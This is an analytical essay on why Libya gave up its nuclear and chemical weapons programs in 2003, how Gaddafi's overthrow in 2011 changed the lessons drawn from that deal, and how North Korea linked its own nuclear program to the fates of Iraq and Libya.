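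In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain indicted two Libyan intelligence agents, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 when Libya would not hand them over. That year Libya let Washington know it was willing to discuss its weapons programs. American officials refused to discuss anything until Libya surrendered the suspects, and the victims' families lobbied hard to keep that policy in place.

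The two governments escaped this deadlock by treating Lockerbie and Libya's weapons as separate issues. In August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed that a Scottish court try the suspects in the Netherlands. UN sanctions would end when Libya settled the Lockerbie case, but American sanctions would remain until it dealt with its weapons. Libya delivered the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks with the United States and Britain began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya formally offered at the first session to end its WMD programs. By October it had also offered to join the treaty banning chemical weapons. The Clinton administration put Lockerbie first, partly because its intelligence agencies saw no urgent danger in Libya's programs. It suspended the talks in 2000 because it feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

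Indyk's account is the main evidence that Libya would have disarmed without a war in Iraq. However, nobody tested the offer, and Libya kept buying. It acquired two advanced centrifuges in September 2000, warhead drawings and uranium hexafluoride around 2001, and about 16 kilograms of other uranium compounds in 2002. Braut-Hegghammer calls this hedging. Gaddafi was seeking a settlement with Washington and preparing in case he did not get one.

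After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gaddafi condemned al-Qaeda, which was also his enemy, and gave the United States intelligence about it. Secret talks resumed in October under William Burns, an American diplomat who found the Libyans "nervous about hidden agendas" and unwilling to say much about nuclear matters. In August 2002 a British minister, Michael O'Brien, raised the weapons with Gaddafi in Libya and received an encouraging answer. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, then persuaded Bush that a weapons deal should lead to normal relations, and wrote to Gaddafi to say so.

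### Nine months of secret bargaining

Libya made its decisive approach in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, told the British intelligence service MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons, and asked the agency to bring in the Americans. The message reached CIA director George Tenet on 21 March, the day after the war began. Bush and Blair agreed at Camp David a few days later to test whether Libya was serious.

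*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) uses interviews with nine former officials, five of whom had negotiated with the Libyans at length, to reconstruct what followed. Tobey had served on Bush's National Security Council staff. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a colleague from MI6 met Kusa in Geneva in mid-April, just after Baghdad fell. Kusa acknowledged that Libya had violated almost every arms control treaty it had signed, and suggested that it would end its secret programs in return for a sign of good faith. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing until it could verify that the programs were gone. The Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts but did not get them.

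Meetings in May and August made little further progress. In early September Gaddafi received the two intelligence officers in the office that American bombers had struck in 1986. He denounced the West for nearly fifteen minutes, then said he wanted to "clean the file." When Kappes asked about WMD, Gaddafi angrily denied having any. He rejected inspections, but said that technical experts might make "visits." By the end of September, almost six months after the fall of Baghdad, Libya had still not shown anyone a site.

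On 3 October American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts that Khan's network was sending to Libya. Four days later, in Tripoli, the negotiators told the Libyans about the seizure. The Libyans replied that the buyers had placed the order before the talks and knew nothing about them. That may have been true, since the contract was at least a year old. Libya nevertheless agreed to a visit by American and British experts, which began on 19 October.

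The visitors learned much about Libya's missiles and chemical weapons, but the Libyans still maintained that the nuclear program was for generating electricity. On 20 November, in a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes gave Kusa a February 2002 recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the centrifuge plant, along with a personal message from Bush saying he wanted friendship. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had sought nuclear weapons and handed over the warhead drawings.

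American troops captured Saddam on 13 December. Three days later, at a London club, Robert Joseph of the National Security Council and British officials argued with Kusa and his colleagues for about six hours over a public statement. The first Libyan draft did not mention any weapons programs. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December and promised to respond positively if Libya clearly admitted to its weapons programs. The next day the Libyan foreign minister announced that his country had decided "with its own free will" to give up the equipment and programs that could produce banned weapons.

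The most sensitive nuclear equipment left Libya by air in January 2004, and most of the rest left by sea in March. After Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, the new government found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. Still, Gaddafi's government had shown foreigners its nuclear program and let them remove it, which no earlier threat or sanction had achieved.

### Fear of sharing Saddam's fate

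Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney used Libya in the 2004 election campaign to defend the Iraq war. Cheney often told audiences that Gaddafi had come forward five days after American soldiers captured Saddam. The dates don't support this version of the argument, because Libya had handed over its warhead drawings before the capture. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said at the time that the capture "didn't have anything to do" with Libya's decision.

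A stronger version of this argument concerns the threat of war over a longer period. Libya's foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, recalled that in 2001 Bush sent word through the Algerian president that Gaddafi must get rid of his weapons or Bush would destroy them. In March 2003 Gaddafi told the French newspaper Le Figaro that it would soon be clear whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya would be targets after Iraq. Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister of Italy, reportedly said Gaddafi told him he would do whatever the Americans wanted because "I saw what happened in Iraq, and I was afraid." The remark is secondhand, but it fits Gaddafi's public mood that spring.

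Braut-Hegghammer offers better evidence, because she drew on interviews in Tripoli and had no need to defend the war. By her account, Gaddafi had been able to pursue both a bomb and better relations with the West as long as nobody forced him to choose. As war with Iraq became more likely, his government concluded that it must either abandon the nuclear project or finish a weapon quickly. The approaching war therefore made it harder to keep pursuing both goals, but did not determine which one Libya would choose.

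Fear could have led Gaddafi to arm or to disarm, and earlier scares had led him to arm. The 1986 U.S. bombing of Libya made him more committed to getting nuclear weapons. Pauly dates Libya's payment for the centrifuge plant to late 2001 or early 2002, when the United States had just overthrown the Taliban and Gaddafi was asking other Arab leaders to vouch for him in Washington. A Libyan newspaper editorial similarly claimed in January 2004 that a frightened Libya would have kept its weapons, as North Korea had.

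The negotiators differed on how much Iraq mattered. Joseph sensed in London that Saddam's capture weighed heavily on the Libyans. Kappes, who knew them better, thought the quick American victory in Afghanistan had deeply impressed them. He also listed motives unrelated to American power, including the decay of Libya's oil industry, a shared enemy in Islamic extremism and the wish to study in the West. On one visit, his hosts showed him a modern clinic that stood empty because Libya had no trained staff for it.

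### Sanctions and the price of a deal

Flynt Leverett worked on Libya in the State Department in 2001 and later joined the National Security Council staff. In *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004), published a month after the announcement, he argued that Bush had drawn the wrong lesson. By his account, Libya had grown tired of isolation in the late 1990s. American diplomats told it exactly what it had to do about Lockerbie and what it would get in return, and then kept their word. This gave Libya reason to believe that giving up its weapons would end the remaining American sanctions. Leverett also noted that the Libyans had made their approach before the war began.

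The sanctions did serious damage. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. Much of its oil equipment was American, and the head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his engineers were searching junkyards for parts. The Security Council formally lifted its own sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for Lockerbie and agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the families. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States abstained from the vote and kept its separate sanctions, citing Libya's WMD programs among its reasons. By that autumn, those programs were the main obstacle to Gaddafi doing business with American oil companies.

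Sanctions help explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, but they explain less well why he made it in 2003. Libya's economy had been worse in the 1990s, when the country increased its nuclear purchases. Oil revenue then roughly doubled, from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003. The same offer of sanctions relief had been open since 1998. Leverett had also helped make the policy he was praising. So had Indyk, who wrote that disarming Libya "did not require a war with Iraq."

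The political scientists Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, reject the choice between force and diplomacy. They treat the case as one of coercive diplomacy, meaning the use of threats and limited force, short of full-scale war, to change another government's policy. They expect it to succeed when the coercing state's strategy meets three criteria and conditions inside the target country make concessions attractive:

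- Proportionality: the demands are no larger than limited means can achieve. Demanding that a government change its policy may meet this test, but demanding that it give up power almost never does.
- Reciprocity: each side understands which reward goes with which concession, and the coercing state neither pays too early nor withholds payment once it is due.
- Coercive credibility: the target believes that refusal will have consequences, which may be economic as well as military.

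Jentleson and Whytock compare three periods of American policy. From 1981 to 1988 the Reagan administration tried to bring Gaddafi down and offered him nothing. This policy met only one of their three criteria, credibility, and Libya made no lasting concessions. From 1989 to 1998 the United States reduced its demands and won UN support for sanctions, but still would not negotiate. Libya sponsored less terrorism but expanded its WMD programs. American policy did not meet all three criteria until 1999. By then Gaddafi had sided with the officials who wanted foreign investment over those who wanted to keep defying the West. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the credible threat of force was a factor, but "probably not the most important one."

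This account explains the long shift in Libyan policy better than either slogan does, but it explains the timing less well. By their reckoning, policy met the criteria from 1999, yet Libya spent three of the next four years buying equipment from Khan. Several conditions also changed together from one period to the next, so comparing the three periods cannot show how much each condition contributed. They count the credible threat in 2003 as helpful, but Pauly argues that it made a deal harder to reach for most of that year.

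### Why a stronger threat was not enough

Pauly's assurance dilemma, in which a stronger threat weakens the promise of restraint, arose in Libya because the country could not disarm without admitting to weapons programs it had denied. That admission would give an American president the justification needed for an attack. Gaddafi raised this fear when Shalgham, his foreign minister, discussed the weapons with him: "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." He added that the Americans had "implicated" Saddam and wanted to do the same to Libya.

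Pauly rates the pressure on Libya at seven dates and records whether it made concessions on its nuclear program.

| Date | Credibility of threats | Severity of threats | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Low | Low | Not rated | No |
| 1986 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001 | Higher | High | Low | No |
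| March 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

He does not claim that assurance explains the outcome in every row. In 1980 Libya saw no serious threat, and from 1986 until 1998 he thinks the United States wanted Gaddafi gone, so there was no bargain to make. (Jentleson and Whytock think Washington had dropped this aim by the early 1990s.) His argument rests on the last two rows, March and December 2003. The threat from the United States was equally credible and severe in both months, but Libya held out in March and conceded in December. Of the conditions he rates, only assurance had changed.

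Pauly identifies several ways in which the negotiators raised it. One was to keep the talks secret from people who might wreck them. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, had wanted Libya added to the "axis of evil" and learned of the deal only when it was public. The negotiators also kept the talks from Israel. In April, when the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room of the Geneva hotel, a British officer hurried off to keep the Libyans from running into him. Excluding everyone who would have preferred to overthrow Gaddafi also gave him evidence that the negotiators did not intend to.

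They also showed the Libyans some of the intelligence they already had. If the CIA had a recording of Matuq ordering centrifuges, Libya gave away little by admitting to the order. Bolton had planned a press conference about the seizure of the ship BBC China, but Tenet stopped him, and the seizure stayed secret until after the deal. At the November meeting, Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Secretary of State Colin Powell might have presented such evidence to the UN, as he had done against Iraq. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the ship had convinced his father that London and Washington were not looking for a pretext to attack.

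Saddam's capture made the threat to Gaddafi more personal without adding any assurance. Pauly reports that Gaddafi then balked, whereas fear alone should have made him hurry to finish the deal. The Libyans suggested postponing the announcement and again asked for a promise that the United States would not try to overthrow him. On the telephone with Blair, Gaddafi worried that he would appear to have surrendered and that the United States would attack once he admitted having the weapons. He agreed after Blair reassured him. The capture therefore did not produce the deal. It caused a slight delay at most, because the hesitation lasted only a few days and the Libyan delegation still went to London during that time.

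The weak point in Pauly's argument is that its table omits the program's prospects, which also changed between March and December. The seizure of the BBC China and the recording of Khan showed Gaddafi that his enemies had penetrated his supply network and could stop his purchases. Tobey thinks this intelligence probably convinced Tripoli that it could not succeed even if it kept trying.

The hypothetical government described earlier shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Once a mistaken strike has made abstaining look riskier, the government builds weapons, because the penalty of 10.8 is less than the benefit of 15. Either of two changes would then make it stop. If it learns that its enemies are watching every shipment and that it cannot finish unseen, the penalty rises to 30. If a believable assurance makes abstaining as safe as before, the penalty returns to 25.8. The quiet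 handling of the seizure showed Gaddafi that he was being watched and reassured him at the same time, and his son's testimony is the main evidence that the reassurance mattered.

Pauly admits that he has less direct evidence of how Tripoli received these signals than of how Washington and London sent them. But Libya's refusal to disarm is not his only evidence that it felt little assurance. The Libyans asked for security guarantees in the spring, insisted on meeting someone senior enough to speak for the whole British government, and told Braut-Hegghammer afterward that Gaddafi had suspected a trap.

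### What Libyan officials said afterward

The Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 denied that fear of sharing Saddam's fate had motivated them. They pointed out that they had entered talks before the invasion, and they felt humiliated when foreign commentators said they had been scared. But they had an incentive to say this while Gaddafi was still in power, and Bush had an incentive to say the opposite while running for reelection. Their other complaints are better evidence of their motives, because people tend to be disappointed about not getting what they had hoped for.

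The Libyans had expected an economic revival and respect abroad. The end of sanctions brought only a limited revival, and they found that other governments still treated them as second-class members of international bodies. They had also wanted a firm guarantee that the regime would survive. The United States and Britain did not give one, although their negotiators indicated that the two countries would sell Libya military equipment. Braut-Hegghammer could not establish exactly what each side had promised or how the other had understood it.

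According to these interviews, the government was also divided. Some officers and revolutionary hard-liners wanted to keep the nuclear program, as did officials who had allegedly made money from the black-market purchases. Reformers, including Saif al-Islam, argued that Libya would be safer than ever without it. Saif al-Islam said one of his father's greatest concerns was that Western governments might support a popular uprising against him once he had given up the program. Gaddafi weighed the danger of an attack by the United States against that of such an uprising, which the invasion of Iraq had not illustrated.

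### How much the invasion explains

Gaddafi had been interested in a deal since at least 1992 and pursued one through his own envoys in 1999, so the war cannot explain his interest. It is harder to know whether he would have completed a deal without the war. He never had to choose between the 1999 offer and Khan's centrifuges, and until 2003 he behaved as though he hoped to keep both. Sanctions and the reformers' influence might well have led him to give up the programs anyway, but probably later, and perhaps only after Khan had delivered more of the plant.

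The threat of war very likely affected when Libya made its approach. Blair had written to Gaddafi in the autumn of 2002, so some reply was due, but it came when American troops were massing in Kuwait and most governments expected an invasion. If Libya drew a lesson from Iraq, it drew it from the preparations for war, because in March 2003 it had not yet seen Saddam lose and could not have known for certain that he had no WMD.

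The invasion itself had much less visible effect. Saddam's government collapsed in April, but fear of a similar attack was not enough to make Libya concede anything verifiable in the six months through September. Libya opened its sites less than two weeks after learning that the CIA and MI6 had seized its centrifuge parts, and it admitted its nuclear weapons program after hearing the recording. The intelligence may have frightened Gaddafi so much only because the invasion had shown what the United States might do with it. Nobody can rule this out without Libyan records, whose fate after 2011 is unknown.

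The invasion may have changed the American and British position as much as the Libyan one. Tobey writes that Bush and Blair were frustrated with how disarmament had gone in Iraq and hoped Libya would be another model. Bush kept telling Kappes to continue when the meetings produced nothing. By December the searchers in Iraq had still found no weapons, and both leaders badly needed a real program to announce. This gave them a strong interest in closing the deal and in treating Gaddafi well afterward, at least for a while.

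Gaddafi could also prove his good faith by handing over what he had, an advantage over Saddam, who could not prove that he had no banned weapons. American aircraft and ships carried away Libyan centrifuges, missiles and warhead drawings. In exchange, the United States eased its sanctions and resumed diplomatic relations. Gaddafi's negotiators had asked for a guarantee of his safety, but he received only a letter from Bush and a verbal assurance from Blair by telephone.

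## How Gaddafi's fall in 2011 changed the lesson

American and British officials at first hoped that other governments would copy the Libyan bargain. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* (Cigar 2012), a study for the Marine Corps University, collects their statements. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification, said in 2004 that she wanted Libya to be "a model for other countries," and Colin Powell recommended its example to Syria. According to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), a South Korean newspaper reported in February 2005 that Ban Ki-moon, then South Korea's foreign minister, had gone to Libya to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il to give up his nuclear weapons. Gaddafi was still advising Iran to give up its nuclear program in 2008, three years before Western aircraft bombed his army.

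### Libya's complaints before the war

Libya's leaders expected more from the bargain than anyone had promised them. Saif al-Islam told a Saudi-owned newspaper at the time that the United States "has committed itself to defend us," and that agreements on military cooperation would follow. The negotiators' accounts contain no such commitment. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, dates Libyan frustration to late 2004, when the weapons and security assurances Libya had hoped for had not arrived and Washington was slow to lift sanctions. By 2005 Gaddafi was complaining publicly that the great powers had not helped Libya with civilian nuclear technology.

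Gaddafi gained some standing abroad. In December 2007 President Nicolas Sarkozy received him in Paris, and France and Libya made a deal worth $10 billion. But he also had to answer Arab critics who said he had given away a counterweight to Israel for nothing. One exiled Libyan journalist sarcastically urged him to find out which officials had surrendered the program and try them for treason.

Gaddafi had little left to bargain with. In November 2009 he held back a shipment of enriched uranium that Libya had agreed to send abroad. Some observers thought he was angry that he had not been able to pitch his tent while attending the UN General Assembly. His son Saif al-Islam instead cited trade restrictions, arms sales and a lack of respect. When Washington left Gaddafi out of a nuclear security summit in April 2010, he said that the Libyan model no longer attracted Iran or North Korea. He was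 asking for rewards, so he had reason to exaggerate, but he had been the model's chief advocate and had stopped promoting it almost a year before the war.

Gaddafi's reported fear that Western governments would support an uprising once he had disarmed turned out to matter more than any of these grievances. Saif al-Islam described this fear to Braut-Hegghammer in the mid-2000s, years before the 2011 uprising, so it can't be hindsight.

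### The intervention

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011, and by mid-March his forces were close to defeating them. On 17 March the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which banned flights over Libya and authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of a foreign occupation (AFRICOM, *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya*). French jets struck first. American strikes began on 19 March, and the U.S. government said they would be limited in "nature, duration, and scope" (AFRICOM, *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya*, 2011). NATO took command at the end of the month and kept bombing until the rebels had won. Rebel fighters captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

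Gaddafi still thought his disarmament should count in his favor. He wrote to the U.S. Congress and the European Parliament asking for an end to the bombing, and reminded them that Libya had canceled its nuclear program voluntarily. But when a Russian reporter asked someone very close to Gaddafi whether the leader regretted anything, the answer was "only that he terminated work on nuclear weapons." Saif al-Islam told Russian television that Libya's experience was a lesson to everyone never to trust NATO. Both were speaking for a government under attack, but Saif al-Islam was also disowning his own policy, since he had been a leading advocate of disarmament in 2003. He also claimed that Iran and North Korea had sent Libya messages calling its disarmament a mistake, but his word is the only evidence for this.

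### What North Korea and Iran said

On 22 March 2011, a spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry told the state news agency, KCNA, that the United States had used "sweet words" about security and better relations to get Libya to disarm, and then "swallowed it up by force." He called the military strength that North Korea had built under its "military-first" policy "a very valuable deterrent." *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* (Griswold, 2011), an article in an American communist newspaper, reprints the main passage of his statement. North Korea drew this lesson from the attack on Libya, five months before Gaddafi lost power.

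Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, spoke about Libya in his Persian New Year address that same week. He mocked Gaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West after an empty threat, and compared the West's inducements to chocolate given to a child. He said Iran had expanded its nuclear capabilities every year despite sanctions and threats. Cigar and Castelli both present these remarks as support for keeping a nuclear program. But in the full speech, published in Arabic translation in the Nun Center for Writing and Translation's *Mishkat al-Nur* (2011), Khamenei was explaining why Arabs had revolted, and he said that Gaddafi's surrender had wounded his people's dignity. He condemned Gaddafi for killing civilians and the West for intervening. He did not say that a bomb would have kept NATO out, though he could hardly have said so in public while Iran denied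 wanting one. However, he later said that the rebels would have won without NATO, as Radio Zamaneh's *Iranian leader condemns NATO interference in Libya* reports. If so, Gaddafi would have fallen even if a bomb had deterred the alliance.

When Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, visited him in Tehran, Khamenei cited Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan in a monologue about the danger of trusting the United States, according to Brookings' *The surreal experience of meeting Khamenei*. He complained that Americans prop up governments and abandon them when they become inconvenient.

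North Korea explicitly linked the two cases in January 2016, after its fourth nuclear test. A KCNA commentary, quoted in Naharnet's *N. Korea Cites Kadhafi's 'Destruction' in Nuke Test Defense*, claimed that Saddam and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after losing the foundations of their nuclear work and giving up their programs "of their own accord." "Of their own accord" describes Libya much better than Iraq, which disarmed under UN orders after losing a war.

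In the spring of 2018, before a planned summit between President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed that North Korea disarm on the "Libya model." Bolton meant Libya's disarmament in 2003 and 2004, but North Korean officials associated the phrase with Gaddafi's fall in 2011. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Kye-gwan replied that his country was "neither Libya nor Iraq," in a statement reproduced in BBC's *North Korea*. He called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with one that had been "at the initial stage of nuclear development."

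Vice President Mike Pence then repeated the comparison. In response, a second North Korean statement, published by the Korea Policy Institute, said the country had "paid a heavy price" for its strength in order to avoid Libya's path. Trump canceled the summit and then held it on the original date, 12 June. North Korea had another grievance. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Kim Jong Un is the Real Artist of the Deal* notes that White House officials had been boasting that their "maximum pressure" had forced Kim to negotiate. By objecting to the Libya model, North Korea was rejecting that boast and resisting a demand to hand over everything at the start.

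### Two different lessons

The invasion of Iraq suggested that having no weapons program is poor protection against attack. Gaddafi's case was different because in 2011 nobody accused him of rebuilding his nuclear program. His opponents had accepted his disarmament and then attacked him for another reason. A government that generalizes from Libya will conclude that a disarmament deal may not hold if circumstances change, even if both sides made it in good faith.

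Changes of leadership only partly explain the West's intervention against Gaddafi. Bush and Blair had left office by 2011, but Sarkozy, who sent the first jets, had himself welcomed Gaddafi to Paris as president. The assurance of 2003 held in a narrow sense, since nobody punished Libya for the weapons it had admitted to. It did not cover how the West would respond if Gaddafi turned his army on his own people.

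The example used earlier, of a government choosing whether to build weapons, shows why it matters how long a promise lasts. Let h be the chance of attack on a disarmed state in any one year, and T the number of years its ruler expects to stay in power. The chance of at least one attack is then

q_abstain = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 1 percent, the total is 4.9 percent over five years, about the same as in the first row of that table. Over 18 years it is 16.5 percent, above the 15.8 percent at which the government starts to build if nothing else changes. A young ruler may therefore need a stronger assurance than an elderly one. Kim Jong Un was in his twenties when he came to power, two months after Gaddafi's death.

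Libya's concessions were also harder to reverse than the West's. Libya handed over its nuclear equipment within months and could not have replaced it quickly. Western governments extended diplomatic relations, trade and good will over several years and could withdraw them at any time. A state that fears such a withdrawal will try to disarm in stages and keep some weapons until the other side has delivered what it promised. The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons and the Libyan Intervention* reports that North Korea insisted on such a phased process because it valued its weapons as a deterrent.

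The two problems need different remedies. Iraq needed a way to prove that it had no weapons, and an opponent that would accept the proof. Neither would have helped Gaddafi, who needed a promise that bound future governments and covered disputes that had not yet arisen. In March 2011, keeping such a promise would have required Western leaders to stand by while he attacked Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and few democratic governments would agree to those terms.

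### Whether a bomb would have saved Gaddafi

A nuclear weapon could not have prevented the uprising against Gaddafi. Crowds brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt that winter without foreign bombing, and a ruler can hardly use a nuclear weapon against his own cities. Middle East Forum's *The Dead Man and His Long Shadow* points out that NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's violent response to the revolt. When Iran crushed mass protests in 2009, the same Western powers only criticized it, although Iran had no bomb either. Disarmament alone therefore does not explain why those powers attacked Libya.

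Nuclear weapons might plausibly have kept NATO from attacking Gaddafi, but it is doubtful that chemical weapons or missiles would have. A Cato Institute commentary argues that the allies would almost certainly have stayed home if he had kept any of the three. Yet Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in 1991, and the coalition attacked it anyway. Gaddafi did have hidden mustard munitions, but they could not deter NATO because it did not know about them.

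Some supporters of the 2003 deal agree with North Korea that a nuclear weapon would have made a difference. Robert Joseph, who helped negotiate the deal, asked people to imagine "the possible nightmare" if Libya had kept its nuclear program and longer-range missiles. The Asia Foundation (2011) quotes an unnamed South Korean who told The New York Times that a collapsing North Korean leadership would threaten to use its weapons to stay in power, and that even a bluff would change "the entire strategy." The danger Joseph thought had been averted is the reason a ruler afraid of being overthrown would want a bomb.

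But Libya would probably not have had a bomb in 2011 if Gaddafi had rejected the deal. The estimates that put it within about five years of a weapon assumed that it could keep buying parts. Khan had supplied only 15 percent of the parts for the enrichment plant, according to The National Interest, and Libya lacked the technology to make the rest. Western intelligence had also penetrated Khan's network by late 2003. Without the deal, Gaddafi would more likely have faced the uprising with an unfinished plant and American sanctions still in force. The plant would have deterred nobody and might have given the allies another reason to attack.

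North Korean officials said in 2011 and 2016 that Libya fell because it had disarmed, but in 2018 they said it had never had much to give up. If the second claim is right, Libya's fall shows little about what happens to a state that surrenders a working deterrent.

### Why a doubtful lesson can still matter

Cigar replies that other governments act on the lesson they believe they learned from Libya, whether or not they understood it correctly. A few hours before the spokesman's remarks appeared, 38 North described how the pattern would look from Pyongyang. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, ended the arms race and lost his country. Saddam accepted inspections and years of foreign control over much of his airspace, and Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs. To North Korea's leaders, all three took the West's economic bait and were punished once they were defenseless.

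Belief in this pattern is easier to document than its effects on policy. Most of Cigar's evidence comes from newspapers, because few national leaders spoke openly, and he assumes that commentary in state-controlled media matches official opinion. Some of the leaders who did speak already held this view before the 2011 war. In 2010, Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, called giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on his territory "a major error." A little private evidence suggests that the North Koreans' feelings about Libya were genuine. Daily NK's *The Libyan Model* describes a North Korean diplomat with long experience in Africa who looked downcast when he called Libya's fate "a real tragedy." He may have felt sympathy for a country he knew, and his reaction does not show that Libya changed his government's policy.

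The intervention may have influenced debates inside governments more than it influenced rulers who had already made up their minds. 38 North predicted that any North Korean official who still favored a deal with the West would now keep quiet. Libyan reformers had won that argument in 2003 by promising that the country would be safer without a nuclear program. After 2011, officials in other countries who made the same case would have to explain Gaddafi's fall. But North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's example can at most have strengthened its determination to keep its weapons.

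## Whether Iraq's fate drove North Korea to build the bomb

North Korea had produced plutonium more than a decade before the invasion of Iraq, and it restarted its reactor and left the NPT while Saddam was still in power. The invasion alone therefore does not explain North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, although North Korean officials said in April 2003 that Iraq had shown the need for a powerful deterrent.

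### A program older than the war

According to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003), North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 only because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of help with nuclear research. It then put off inspections for more than five years. Once inspections began, the IAEA found large discrepancies in what North Korea had declared, and in February 1993 it demanded access to two suspected plutonium stores at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex. North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, on the last day of the notice period, and opened talks with the United States.

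Those talks produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring and promised to dismantle the facilities eventually. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, normal relations and formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea. By then many analysts believed North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. About 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough for several more, stayed in storage at Yongbyon.

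The freeze on North Korea's plutonium program ended in a dispute over uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang, and his delegation reported that the North Koreans had admitted to a secret enrichment program. North Korea denied making the admission. Washington and its allies stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea retaliated by expelling the inspectors and preparing to restart its reactor. When it left the NPT in January 2003, it still said it had "no intention of making nuclear weapons."

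| Date | North Korea's step | Distance from the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Announces for the first time that it will leave the NPT | 10 years before |
| October 1994 | Agrees to freeze plutonium production | 8 years before |
| December 2002 | Expels IAEA inspectors | 3 months before |
| 10 January 2003 | Announces its withdrawal from the NPT again | 10 weeks before |
| Mid-January 2003, by its own later account | Begins separating plutonium from the stored fuel rods | 2 months before |
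| February 2003 | Restarts the Yongbyon reactor | A few weeks before |
| April 2003 | Tells American officials that it has nuclear weapons | 5 weeks after |
| End of June 2003, by its own later account | Finishes separating the plutonium | 3 months after |
| February 2005 | Declares publicly that it has made nuclear weapons | Nearly 2 years after |
| 9 October 2006 | Tests a nuclear device | 3½ years after |

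The dates for the plutonium come from Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, who visited Yongbyon in January 2004. He found the storage pond empty, and his hosts handed him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal. They told him they had processed all the rods in one continuous run from mid-January to the end of June 2003. Hecker could not check those dates, and North Korea had an interest in seeming further along than it was. Du Preez and Potter, writing on 8 April 2003, knew only of reports that North Korea had begun moving the rods, and they saw "relative restraint" in its nuclear work during the three weeks of war in Iraq. But if Hecker's hosts were telling the truth, North Korea had begun making bomb material while UN inspectors were still working in Baghdad.

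### What its officials said about Iraq

In late March 2003, as American troops advanced on Baghdad, North Korea's ruling party newspaper, Rodong Sinmun, blamed Iraq's "concession and compromise" for the country's troubles. According to a Washington Post report carried by Dawn, the newspaper argued that North Korea would already have met the same fate if it had accepted demands for inspection and disarmament. In its view, the invasion showed that North Korea had been right to refuse them.

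On 3 April the same newspaper argued that the United States had not attacked North Korea in the fifty years since the Korean War solely because of "our powerful military power". The article, which appears in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* (2003), did not mention nuclear weapons. It attributed this success to the "military-first" policy, which put the army's needs ahead of everything else. Kim Jong Il, leader from 1994 to 2011, had adopted that policy in the 1990s, so North Korean writers already had a doctrine they could use to interpret the Iraq war.

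The most quoted statement came from a Foreign Ministry spokesman on 6 April. He said that allowing "disarming through inspection" had sparked the war in Iraq instead of averting it. He argued that even a non-aggression treaty would not help, because neither world opinion nor the UN Charter had stopped the United States. He drew the lesson from Iraq that only a "physical deterrent force" strong enough to defeat the most modern weapons could prevent a war.

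The spokesman was responding to an American request that the Security Council discuss North Korea on 9 April, and he warned the Council that this would be a prelude to war. He did not say what the deterrent was. Fox News noted on 10 April, the day the withdrawal from the NPT took effect, that North Korea had never said it was developing nuclear weapons. Du Preez and Potter thought the phrase could mean a nuclear bomb or the artillery North Korea already had aimed at Seoul.

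North Korea became more explicit over the next two months. On 30 April, its Foreign Ministry said that American policy had compelled the country to possess a "necessary deterrent force," according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003). As evidence, the ministry cited the "axis of evil" speech and the Pentagon's 2002 review of nuclear policy, both from more than a year before the invasion.

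On 12 May KCNA (2003) published a long report declaring "nullified" the 1992 agreement in which North and South Korea had renounced nuclear weapons. Iraq appears near the end, as a "bloody lesson" to the world. Most of the report is about older grievances, beginning with the nuclear missiles that the United States placed in South Korea in the 1950s and including the Clinton administration's 1994 plan to bomb Yongbyon and the joint exercises of the 1990s. KCNA said the government had realized that denuclearization was "a mere fantasy" after an American envoy visited in October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq.

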